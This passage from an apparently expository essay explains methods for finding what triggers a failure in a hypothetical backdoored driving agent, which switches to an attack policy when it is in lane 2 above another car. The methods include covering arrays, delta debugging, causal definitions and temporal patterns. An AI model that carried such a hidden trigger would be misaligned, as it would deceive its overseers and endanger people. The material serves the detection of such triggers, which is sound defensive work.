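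This works only if the trigger is a pair of true conditions and the agent attacks every time the pair occurs. If the absence of something could be part of the trigger, like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's example, another 12 pairs remain after the first six runs. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as being in lane 4 and above another car. Software for generating covering arrays can account for this. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 combinations are valid, and nine of them cover every valid pair.

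It is less clear how large the groups of factors need to be. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, cite a series of studies in which one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. However, *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that, in software that controls trains, tests of all pairs detected 52% of the faults that researchers had inserted, and tests of all groups of four detected only 60%. Inserted faults may differ from accidental ones, but the result is a good reason not to treat passing all pairwise tests as proof that an agent has no trigger. It also suggests that some faults depend on more than the combination of values, such as their timing.

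Testers of driving systems now use these methods too. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses covering arrays to choose a small set of test scenarios that covers combinations of two or three factors, such as speed, road friction and lighting. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many pairs of features a set of simulated drives covers, because failures often come from an interaction between the context and a vehicle's behaviour.

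Cui and colleagues record what happened in each drive separately from what the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In their main experiment, a world model generated the drives, and 304 of 360 requests produced all the requested conditions, while the other 56 did so only partly. A covering array for Highway could have similar gaps. If policy A leaves lane 2 before the blue car is in position, the planned "lane 2 and above" run doesn't cover that pair, and an analyst who relies on the plan will wrongly rule it out as a trigger.

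### Delta debugging

A covering array is useful before anyone knows which combinations fail. When there is already a failing run, *delta debugging* can reduce it to the parts that matter. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, start with one case that works and one that fails, and list the differences between them. Their algorithm then proceeds as follows:

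1. Split the differences into two groups, and test each group by itself.
2. If a group still produces the failure, discard everything else and start again with that group.
3. If no group does, leave out one group at a time and test what remains. If the failure still occurs, discard the group that was left out.
4. If neither approach works, split the differences into smaller groups and try again.

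The algorithm stops when removing any single remaining difference would prevent the failure. Cleve and Zeller call this result *1-minimal*. In one test, a web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced them to three in 39 runs.

Suppose a normal run and an attack by the planted agent differ in ten conditions, with "lane 2" third and "above" eighth. Neither the first five nor the last five produce an attack, because each half contains only one part of the trigger. The algorithm then tries four smaller groups, and when none of those produces an attack either, it leaves out one group at a time. The attack still occurs without conditions 4 and 5, so the algorithm discards them. It later discards 9 and 10, then 1 and 2, and finally 6 and 7, arriving at "lane 2 and above" after 16 different runs.

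For such a short list, removing each condition separately from the failing run would be quicker. That takes ten runs, and the attack stops only when "lane 2" or "above" is missing. Delta debugging is more useful for long lists. For *n* differences, it needs *n*² + 3*n* tests in the worst case, or 130 for ten, but only about log₂ *n* in the best case.

The result can also be incomplete. If either factor were enough to trigger an attack, the first five conditions would produce one because they include "lane 2". The algorithm would discard the other five, including "above", and after four runs it would return "lane 2" alone, which reproduces the attack but leaves out the other trigger. Yaacov and colleagues likewise note that a scene can have more than one minimal group of obstacles sufficient for a crash. A simple check is to repeat the original failing run with only "lane 2" removed. If the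 attack still happens, there must be another trigger.

Researchers have adapted delta debugging to simulations of physical systems. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a similar method that removes one vehicle from a driving scenario and leaves it out if the failure still occurs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies the idea to lifts and robots. A simulated day in a building can include thousands of passenger arrivals, and only the few just before a bad decision may matter. The same test can pass once and fail the next time, so the method repeats runs and compares the results statistically before discarding anything.

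These methods all depend on recognizing the original failure. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which creates variations of driving scenarios that have already failed, distinguishes variations that don't fail from those that fail in a different way. Policy A might misjudge a gap and collide while the experimenter is testing "above" alone. If the algorithm counted any collision as a failure, it would then discard "lane 2" and return the wrong trigger. Counting only attacks as failures avoids this error.

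### When to prefer the shorter explanation

"Above" is a shorter explanation than "lane 2 and above", but it predicts collisions in more situations. It covers every run that the longer one covers, plus those in which the agent is above another car but not in lane 2. The invented log has 50 of these additional runs. If "above" were the trigger, about 45 of them should have ended in a collision, but only one did, so the shorter explanation is wrong.

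An explanation can also include too many conditions. Adding "in dense traffic" to "in lane 2 and above another car" implies that the agent is safe in that position when traffic is lighter. In the log, that position was just as dangerous in lighter traffic, so density doesn't belong in the explanation.

The shorter explanation is therefore preferable when the extra condition makes no difference in runs where the two explanations predict different results. If nobody has done those runs, being shorter is not evidence that an explanation is right. Testing the shorter one first can still make sense, because one or two factors often account for a software failure.

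How much an explanation should include also depends on what its reader already knows. In *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), Halpern describes a forest so wet that a fire requires both lightning and a dropped match. Under his definition, an explanation must be sufficient in every situation the reader considers possible and contain nothing superfluous. Someone who knows nothing about the fire therefore needs to hear about both the lightning and the match, while someone who already knows that lightning struck needs to hear only about the match.

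Similarly, "above another car" is a complete explanation for a developer who tests the agent only in lane 2. It becomes wrong if the developer copies it into a general list of the agent's triggers, because readers would assume it also applies in lanes 1 and 3.

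## Finding which of many vehicles or objects mattered

Two conditions have only four combinations, so an experimenter can test them all. A crash on a track with 15 obstacles is harder to explain, because 15 obstacles form 32,768 possible groups. Removing the obstacles one at a time would be quicker, but it can miss two obstacles that matter if either one would cause the crash without the other.

### Why the but-for test fails

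Elimelech and colleagues give an example of *overdetermination* in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest where one match is enough to start a fire. If either arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would still have burned, so neither match passes the but-for test.

The test also gives the wrong result when one cause produces the effect before another can, which philosophers call *preemption*. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though her rock broke the bottle.

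A better definition should treat the two arsonists alike but distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes one that does. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. A set of facts X = x is then an *actual cause* of an outcome φ if it meets three requirements:

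1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. Changing X to some other value x′ prevents φ, if the experimenter may also hold some other variables W at the values w that they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two requirements.

In symbols, the second requirement is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the model, u stands for the background circumstances, and the square brackets contain the interventions. If W is empty, this is just the but-for test. The third requirement removes irrelevant facts. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

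In the bottle example, Halpern's model includes whose rock hit as well as who threw. Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle, so Halpern holds "Billy's rock hits" at false. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws. In the arson example, only removing both matches prevents the fire, so the two matches together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause".

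Halpern also applies the definition to amounts. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause, because neither dumped enough by itself. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause, as with the arsonists. If it takes 80, A is a cause and B is not, because only A dumped enough by itself. Halpern notes that the law would typically still count B as a contributor.

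### Two cars below the planted agent

Suppose the green car enters lane 2 with a blue car level with it in lane 3 and a grey car 9 metres further along, also in lane 3. Either one is close enough to make "above" true. Policy B takes over and hits the blue car, but would have hit the grey one if the blue one had not been there. Leaving aside any crashes by policy A, and writing ∨ for "or", the equations are

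attack = lane 2 ∧ (blue ∨ grey)

hits blue = attack ∧ blue

hits grey = attack ∧ grey ∧ ¬(hits blue)

collision = hits blue ∨ hits grey.

Here "blue" and "grey" mean that the car is present. Halpern's definition gives different answers for the attack and the collision.

| Outcome | Lane 2 | Blue car | Grey car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | cause | part of a cause, with grey | part of a cause, with blue |
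| Collision | cause | cause | not a cause |

The attack is like the forest fire, because either car alone is enough to start the attack. The collision is like the broken bottle. The green car never hit the grey one, so an experimenter can hold "hits grey" at false for the green car, and removing the blue car then prevents the collision.

A developer who looked only at the collision would conclude that the grey car didn't matter, even though the switch to policy B responds to both cars. Neither car passes the but-for test for the attack, but the condition "above another car" does, because it becomes false only when both cars are gone. This is a good reason to describe a trigger as a condition rather than a particular object.

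The answers also depend on which variables the model contains. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) shows that a model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, because both play the same role. The model needs a variable whose value depends on which throw broke the bottle. The blue and grey cars would also be interchangeable without the two "hits" variables.

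Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer may name the design of the road as the cause, while a sociologist may name a pub near the highway. A model can support either answer, depending on which variables it includes.

Extra variables can create unwanted causes too. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. But if the model has a variable for "the train goes left", an analyst can hold it at false. Without the flip, the train then has no track to take, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern addresses this by considering how normal the imagined situation is. A train that doesn't go left when the switch points left is less normal than what actually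 happened, so this situation is poor evidence that the flip caused the arrival.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

A computer can check a suspected cause quickly if it has all the equations. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) reports checks that take less than five seconds for models with more than 4,000 true-or-false variables. Nobody has such equations for a neural network that drives a car, so Elimelech and colleagues and Yaacov and colleagues treat the car as a black box and learn about it only by running the simulation.

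The model has two layers. The first contains one variable per obstacle, equal to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if the experimenter has removed it. The second contains only the outcome O, which is 1 if the car crashes into the same obstacle as in the original run and 0 otherwise.

A *sufficient set* is a group of obstacles that reproduces the original crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary set* is a group whose removal from the original scene stops that crash. In both cases, no smaller part of the group may have the same effect. With u₀ for the empty track and u₁ for the original scene, the main requirements are

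sufficient set S: (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1] (O = 1)

necessary set N: (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0] (O = 0).

Yaacov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that crashes into obstacle 6.

| Starting scene | Change | Original crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty track | add 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| Empty track | add 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| Original scene | remove 3 | yes |
| Original scene | remove 1 and 3 | no |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient set, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Obstacle 3 isn't necessary by itself, because 1 can take its place. Obstacles 1 and 3 together form a necessary set, although they could not reproduce the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6, which the car hits, would also prevent the crash, but Yaacov and colleagues ignore this solution as uninteresting.

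A tester can use the sufficient set to reproduce the failure, keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and varying the rest to look for more crashes of the same kind. This helps when crashes are rare. The necessary set identifies a small change that is enough to prevent the failure. Removing a sufficient set may not prevent the failure. In the Highway example, the blue car is enough to start an attack, but if an experimenter removes it, the grey car still starts one.

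Checking the rest of the run also matters for prevention, because O becomes 0 as soon as the original crash disappears, even if the car hits a different obstacle instead.

Knowing some of the sufficient sets is not enough to work out the necessary ones. Suppose adding obstacles never prevents this crash. A necessary set must then include at least one obstacle from every sufficient set, since any sufficient set left intact would still cause the crash. If the two known sufficient sets are the only ones, removing obstacle 5 is enough, because it belongs to both. But if obstacles 1, 3 and 6 form another sufficient set, removing obstacle 5 would not prevent the crash. Both possibilities fit all four results in the table.

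A necessary set is also an actual cause under Halpern's definition. The reason appears in a proof in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) about variables that do not influence one another. Holding some of these variables at their actual values does not affect the others, so W, the set of variables held fixed, can be empty. The definition then requires only that the group as a whole passes a but-for test and that no smaller group does.

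A two-layer model can handle overdetermination, but it lacks the intermediate variables needed to handle preemption. Recording which obstacle the car hit partly makes up for this. If the outcome is "hits the blue car" instead of "collision", removing the blue car alone changes the outcome, and the model correctly leaves out the grey car.

### Degree of responsibility

An obstacle's *degree of responsibility* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it, or 0 if no necessary set does. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2, and obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1.

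Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses elections to explain degrees of responsibility. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining six could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the winner's six voters could have changed the result by switching, so each has a responsibility of 1. Those six responsibilities add up to 6, so they are not shares of the outcome.

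Responsibility also differs from blame. In another of Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a properly parked car can have a responsibility of 1 for a crash that was entirely the agent's fault.

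### The search algorithm

Calculating responsibility exactly would take too many runs, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate it and use the estimate to guide their search for a necessary set:

1. Run the failing scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that the experimenter is willing to remove.
2. Remove a random group of these obstacles, rerun the scene, and note whether the original crash still happens. Repeat this a fixed number of times with different groups.
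3. Keep the groups whose removal stopped the crash, but discard any that contain a smaller such group.
4. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it.
5. Rank the obstacles by this estimate. Remove the top one from the original scene, then the top two, then the top three, until the crash stops.
6. Check whether a smaller group within the removed obstacles would also have been enough.

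Suppose the crash stops when the algorithm removes obstacles 1, 2 and 3, and also when it removes 1, 3 and 4. Neither group contains the other, so all four obstacles get an estimate of 1/3. If a later sample shows that removing only 1 and 3 is enough, the algorithm discards both larger groups. Obstacles 1 and 3 now get 1/2, while 2 and 4 get 0. If the algorithm has found no other group whose removal stops the crash, step 5 finds the necessary set in two runs.

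Bad estimates slow the search but do not prevent it from finding a necessary set, because step 5 eventually removes every obstacle on the list. This works only if removing them all stops the crash. If the experimenter keeps obstacle 6 in place and the car would hit it even on an otherwise empty track, the list contains no necessary set.

Elimelech and colleagues use nearly the same method to find a set of obstacles sufficient to cause the crash. They estimate responsibility by removing obstacles, but in step 5 they start with an empty track and add the highest-ranked obstacles until the original crash returns.

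Step 6 can take many runs. A sufficient set must meet a stricter requirement than the result of delta debugging, because no smaller group of any size may reproduce the crash. Ten obstacles have 1,024 subsets, whereas seven have only 128, so a ranking that puts the important obstacles near the top can save hundreds of runs.

### Results with 6 to 15 obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues tested their method on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, their simple simulator of a car on an obstacle track. The crashes all happened on the same shape of track, eight for each number of obstacles. They compared the guided search with an exhaustive one that tried every group of obstacles the car had observed. All figures in the table are medians.

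| Obstacles | Smallest sufficient set | Guided result before step 6 (200 samples) | Runs, exhaustive | Runs, guided (100 samples) | Runs, guided (200 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 6 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

Two or three obstacles were usually enough to reproduce a crash, even on a track with 15. With step 6, the guided search matched the smallest size in every case. Without that step, it needed only 105 to 109 runs with 100 samples, but the sets it found were two to three times too large.

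With six obstacles, exhaustive search needed the fewest runs because it had only 64 groups to try. With 15 obstacles, guided search with 200 samples took about a third as many runs. Using only 100 samples took more runs overall, because the worse ranking left a larger group for step 6 to reduce.

However, this comparison makes the exhaustive search look worse than it needs to be. It tried every group even after finding an answer. If it had tried smaller groups first and stopped at the first success, finding a set of three among 12 obstacles would have taken at most

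1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 runs,

which is fewer than the guided search's 335. For 15 obstacles, the limit would have been 576, and the typical number would have been lower. The results are good evidence that small sufficient sets exist, but weak evidence that the guided search finds them faster.

### Results with 15 to 19 obstacles

Yaacov and colleagues used a fairer comparison in their study of necessary sets. Their exhaustive search tried smaller groups first and stopped as soon as one worked. They tested 1,500 crashes on 12 kinds of track in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, and the car observed all of them. The obstacle it hit stayed in place, so the algorithm had to look for a less obvious way to prevent the crash.

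With 50 random samples, the guided search needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one for every combination of track and number of obstacles. It needed 22% to 78% fewer runs in LiteRacer but only 5% to 28% fewer in MetaDrive, where the ranking sometimes saved barely more runs than the sampling required.

Some crashes still took many runs to explain. On short, narrow LiteRacer tracks with straight and curved segments and 19 obstacles, the guided search took 2,305 runs and the exhaustive search 3,169. At the speed of the team's other experiments, 2,305 runs would take roughly an hour, which is manageable for a few important crashes but slow for a log with thousands of them.

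### Preventing the crash with a small change

Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary sets help find a similar scene without the crash. Their method uses a third of its runs to look for necessary sets. It then repeatedly picks one of these sets and moves its obstacles by random amounts, leaving the other obstacles in place. They compared this with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, a debugging tool that learns from passing and failing runs.

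*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, which is designed for systems whose inputs change over time. DeCaF trains a model to predict which inputs will pass, uses it to suggest a passing input close to the failing one, and checks that input in the simulator. In one example, a car's engine exceeded 4,750 revolutions per minute, and DeCaF found that changing the throttle at two points and the brake at one prevented this. DeCaF also produces a readable rule, such as an upper limit on the throttle during the first seven seconds.

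The version in the comparison uses both a decision tree with a formula at each end point and a search for the most similar passing run. In Ghazal and colleagues' own tests, it did best of six versions, fixing an average of 82% of failures across three simulated systems. The two versions that used random search averaged 55% and 46%.

The methods ranked differently with obstacles. In LiteRacer, necessary sets and random changes both prevented the original crash every time with a budget of 400 runs, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder, and the table shows the success rates on two of its tracks with 200 runs per crash, averaged over the five obstacle counts.

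| MetaDrive track | Necessary sets | Random changes | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 89% | 80% | 68% |
| Straight | 80% | 44% | 36% |

Necessary sets also led to smaller changes. Among crashes that all three methods prevented with 400 runs, the scenes made using necessary sets were closer to the originals than DeCaF's in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. This method took about as long as making random changes, and DeCaF was slower.

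The comparison with DeCaF is weaker evidence for necessary sets than the comparison with random changes, because DeCaF had to work with unfamiliar inputs and far less data. Ghazal and colleagues allowed up to 300 simulation steps to find each training example and collected 30 or 50 examples per requirement, which is thousands of simulations. Yaacov and colleagues allowed at most 400 simulations per crash. In the comparison with random changes, both methods move obstacles at random and differ mainly in which ones they move. On the straight track, concentrating on a necessary set nearly doubled the success rate.

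### What it means to remove something

The way to remove something is not always obvious. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) have to replace a pixel to "remove" it, using a fixed colour or part of another image, for example, and the choice of replacement can change which pixels seem to matter.

Kelly and Chockler also show that adding parts of the input back can change the result. An image classifier recognised a ladybug from a small group of pixels and from the full photograph, but labelled it a newt when given the small group plus a few more pixels from the same photograph. Similarly, an extra obstacle could make a car take a different path and miss the obstacle it would have hit. A set of obstacles that is enough to cause a crash on an otherwise empty track may therefore not cause one when other obstacles are present.

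One solution is to test the set against several backgrounds. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter sufficient set that has to work with every masking method on a chosen list. Ghazal and colleagues test repairs in a similar way, keeping the changed inputs and giving the others 50 different sets of random values. A tester could likewise keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and repeatedly scatter the others at random to see how often the crash returns.

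The obstacle studies also assume that repeating a scene always gives the same result. If the outcome is partly random, a crash may fail to recur after the algorithm removes a harmless obstacle. The algorithm would then treat that obstacle alone as a necessary set and discard every larger group containing it, including groups that mattered.

In traffic, removing one car can also make other drivers react. Halpern's definition can represent these reactions by treating the other cars' movements as the variables in W, but the two-layer model cannot represent them.

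Replaying the other cars' recorded movements amounts to putting those movements in W and holding them at their actual values, while letting the other cars react leaves W empty. Suppose that removing a car prevents the crash when the traffic is replayed but not when it can react. The car fails the but-for test, because without it another driver's reaction leads to a crash anyway, but it still meets Halpern's second requirement. As with the train, this is convincing only if the replayed situation is reasonably normal.

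## When the failure comes long after the trigger

In the overtaking run, the green car hit the blue one two seconds after entering lane 2. When a crash comes later, much more happens between the trigger and the crash, and some of it looks more suspicious than the trigger.

Consider a variant of the planted agent in which policy B, once started, stays in control for the rest of the run.

| Time | What happens |
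|---|---|
| 3.0 s | Policy A drives the green car in lane 3, behind a slower blue car |
| 4.0 s | The green car enters lane 2 with the blue car 9 metres ahead in lane 3. "Lane 2 and above" first holds, and policy B takes over |
| 4.0–6.0 s | The green car speeds up until it is level with the blue car |
| 6.0 s | It turns towards the blue car, which brakes and escapes |
| 6.5 s | It crosses into lane 3, so the condition no longer holds |
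| 7.0 s | It chases a grey car in lane 3, going faster than policy A ever drives |
| 8.5 s | It is 6 metres behind the grey car and closing at 6 metres per second |
| 9.5 s | It hits the grey car |

The trigger put policy B in control, policy B changed how the car drove, and that driving led to the collision. An analyst who looked only at the last two seconds would find a high speed, a short gap and a car directly behind another one. All three resulted from the trigger, which was no longer present by then.

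The but-for test doesn't separate them. Moving the grey car away at 8.5 seconds prevents this collision, so the short gap passes the test, as most links in a causal chain do. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car with a distracted driver. An obstacle detector signals a driving assistant, which brakes. Switching off either device leads to a collision, so both are but-for causes of the safe stop, although the assistant only reacted to the detector's signal.

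Two more runs can show whether the short gap was a trigger or only a link. In one, the experimenter creates the gap without the trigger by placing the green car 6 metres behind the grey one, at the same speeds and with policy A in control. The green car can avoid a collision by braking at 6²/(2 × 6) = 3 metres per second squared, which is well within a car's ability. If policy A brakes, the gap doesn't produce the fault. In the other run, the experimenter keeps the trigger and moves the grey car out of reach at 7 seconds. If the green car goes after someone else, the fault didn't need the gap either.

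### Undoing the condition at different times

Suppose the experimenter restores the run at 3 seconds and moves the blue car back 40 metres. The green car can now enter lane 2 with no car below it. The grey car is far ahead and as fast as policy A, so the green car never draws level with it. The condition never holds, and there is no attack.

The same change at 5 seconds comes too late. "Above" becomes false, and the green car has not yet turned towards anyone, but policy B is already in control. The green car steers into lane 3 after the grey car and hits it. If the experimenter had tried only this run, "lane 2 and above" would have looked irrelevant. This is why the definition of a trigger requires preventing the condition *in time*.

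The change at 5 seconds might work with a different agent. The table compares three agents that all turn towards the blue car at 6.0 seconds if nobody intervenes.

| Condition undone at | B starts at once and stays on | B drives only while the condition holds | B starts after the condition has held for two seconds, then stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | no attack | no attack | no attack |
| 5.0 s | attack | no attack | no attack |
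| 6.2 s | attack continues | policy A takes over again | attack continues |

The first agent has a lasting trigger and the second has a passing one. The run at 5 seconds can't distinguish the second agent from the third, so the experimenter also needs a run in which the condition ends after the attack has started. In that run, the experimenter should compare how the agents steer rather than whether they collide, because the second agent may already be moving sideways too fast to avoid a collision.

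For the first agent, the experimenter can also search for the moment when undoing the condition no longer prevents the failure. At one decision a second, a 9.5-second run has about ten moments to try, and a binary search finds the cutoff in four runs if the result changes only once. The cutoff is at 4 seconds, when the trigger occurred. For the second agent, the same search would find the start of the attack, two seconds after the condition first held.

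### Actions that respond to the change

After undoing the condition, the experimenter has to let the green car's later actions change. If they replayed its recorded steering and speed from 3 seconds onwards, it would still swerve into lane 3 and hit the grey car, and the trigger would seem to have had no effect. The agent's memory and the policy in control also have to be free to change, because the trigger works by changing them. The random numbers should stay the same, as in any counterfactual run.

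Later actions also complicate listing the causes of a crash. Suppose the green car entered lane 2 at 4 seconds, but would have entered it at 5 seconds if it had stayed in lane 3. Preventing the crash then takes two changes, one at each decision. The but-for test therefore gives a cause with two parts, entering lane 2 at 4 seconds and staying there at 5. But in the actual run, the car had no reason to enter lane 2 at 5 seconds because it was already there.

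*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a similar case, in which an assassin poisons a glass of water but would have poisoned it a little later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing both decisions, but they argue that only the first belongs to the cause. Under their rule, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent had the same information when choosing it in the recorded run and in the altered one. Any other action that has to change is a *contingency*, which the experimenter must control to run the test but should not list as a cause.

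Halpern's definition, which lets an experimenter hold some facts at their actual values, gives the same answer for the poisoned water. The two definitions give different answers when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. With the poison held in the wine, moving the antidote there would have saved the victim, so Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard could not have prevented the death, because the assassin would always have poisoned the other drink. They argue that ruling out abnormal situations doesn't fix this, because it would leave the death with no cause at all.

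The researchers tested how often the definitions disagree in a card game between two teams of two. In half of the six-round games, at least two of one team's twelve actions were causes under Halpern's definition but contingencies under the researchers' rule. The players followed simple, known rules, so the rate may differ for other agents.

The choice also affects responsibility. Under the usual measure, an assassin who would have given up has a responsibility of 1 for the death, while one who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, because preventing the death takes more changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent's own contingencies, which gives both assassins a responsibility of 1. Otherwise, a driving program could reduce its responsibility for a crash by being ready to make the same mistake again.

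### Effects through other agents' reactions

Other drivers respond to the trigger too. The blue car braked at 6 seconds, and the green car then went after the grey one. To measure how much of an effect depends on such reactions, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, compare three versions of a run:

1. The first agent takes a different action, and everyone responds.
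2. The first agent takes its recorded action, and everyone acts as recorded.
3. The first agent takes its recorded action, but one chosen agent behaves as in version 1. All the others act as recorded.

The difference between versions 2 and 3 is the part of the effect that passes through the chosen agent. In version 1 of the Highway run, the green car stays in lane 3 at 4 seconds and the blue car has no reason to brake. In version 3, the green car attacks as recorded but the blue car doesn't brake, so the green car hits the blue car instead of the grey one. There is a collision whether or not the blue car brakes, so the blue driver's reaction explains which car the green one hit, but not why there was a crash.

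A later paper by the same group divides up the whole effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated the treatment of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended treatments, and a clinician could override them. In one failed case, they estimated that overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. They divided this effect into two parts:

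0.82 ≈ 0.374 (through the clinician's and AI's later actions) + 0.446 (through changes in the patient's condition).

They then divided the first part between the clinician and the AI using the *Shapley value*, which averages each one's contribution over every order in which the two could be added to the calculation. This is necessary because when two agents react to each other, their separate effects often don't add up to their joint effect. The clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. If so, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame, and the other 26.5% would correspond to the AI's reactions.

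These figures depend on an assumption about how random events would have turned out in the altered run, which recordings alone cannot confirm. Dividing the effect of entering lane 2 among the drivers would show how the damage spread, but not which condition triggered policy B.

### Causes as patterns over time

A list of events can be complete and still leave out how they worked together. Suppose that in a short clip, "lane 2" and "above" are both true at each of two decisions, and policy B takes over by the end. One agent may switch as soon as both conditions hold. Another may switch only if they hold at two decisions in a row. Marking the relevant events gives the same four entries for both agents, but the causes are different patterns:

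first agent: eventually (lane 2 ∧ above)

second agent: always (lane 2 ∧ above).

An experimenter has to break the condition at both decisions to stop the first agent from switching, but breaking it at either one is enough to stop the second.

*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of cause, which Coenen and colleagues had introduced. In its simplest form, the definition requires that the pattern and the effect both occur in the recorded run, and that the effect not occur in the closest altered runs without the pattern. It also requires that no narrower pattern meet both of these requirements.

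For the first agent, "always" fails the second requirement because breaking the condition at one decision still lets the other decision start policy B. If the clip was recorded on a dry road, "eventually (lane 2 ∧ above), or the road is wet" fails the third requirement because the part about the road is unnecessary.

One altered run is closer to the recording than another if it makes only some of the other's changes. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) point out in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* that many pairs of runs then cannot be ranked. A run that changes only the first decision is neither closer nor further away than one that changes only the second, so the definition has to consider both.

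When runs are endless, there may also be no altered run closest to the actual one. If a signal is on at every step of the actual run and eventually stops for good in the altered runs, stopping it one step later always gives a closer run. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore require that for every altered run without the pattern, there is one at least as close that lacks both the pattern and the effect.

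The tool CORP finds such patterns automatically. In one faulty circuit, the cause consisted of four input values spread over three steps, and changing any of them removed the error. In tests on programs that share a resource among users, the slowest case was a program with 46 states, which took 33 seconds. CORP needs a complete model of the system with a finite number of states, so for a neural network that drives a car, the patterns are more useful as precise hypotheses to test by rerunning the simulation.

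Sometimes the cause is how long something took. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) extends the approach to systems with real-valued delays. In its example, two components must never be in a critical state together, and each stays there for exactly three time units. One enters after one unit and the other after two, so they overlap. The method finds two causes for each component, its entry into the critical state and its short wait beforehand. Similarly, a car might enter a junction safely after waiting four seconds but crash after waiting two, and a list of its actions without their timing would be the same in both cases.

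Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, look instead for the events that guarantee an outcome whatever else happens. Their example is a program that shares a resource between two users but never serves user 2 again once user 1 has made a request. In the recorded run, both users make requests at every step. User 1's first request is a sufficient reason for user 2 never getting access, and later requests are unnecessary. That first request is a lasting trigger, like the one that starts policy B at 4 seconds. A search just before user 2's latest refusal would also find a request from user 1, but that request made no difference to the outcome.

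### Blaming the agent that reports the failure

Teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another have the same problem. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed web search in which the last agent reports "no results found". Existing methods often attribute the failure to that agent, even if an earlier one wrote too narrow a search query.

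Researchers usually define the responsible step as a *decisive error*, a step whose correction would have made the task succeed. If there are several, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses the earliest, as is usual. Finding that step properly would require correcting steps and rerunning the agents. It takes less work to have a language model read the log and judge what a correction would have done, as in *Who Broke the System?* (2026).

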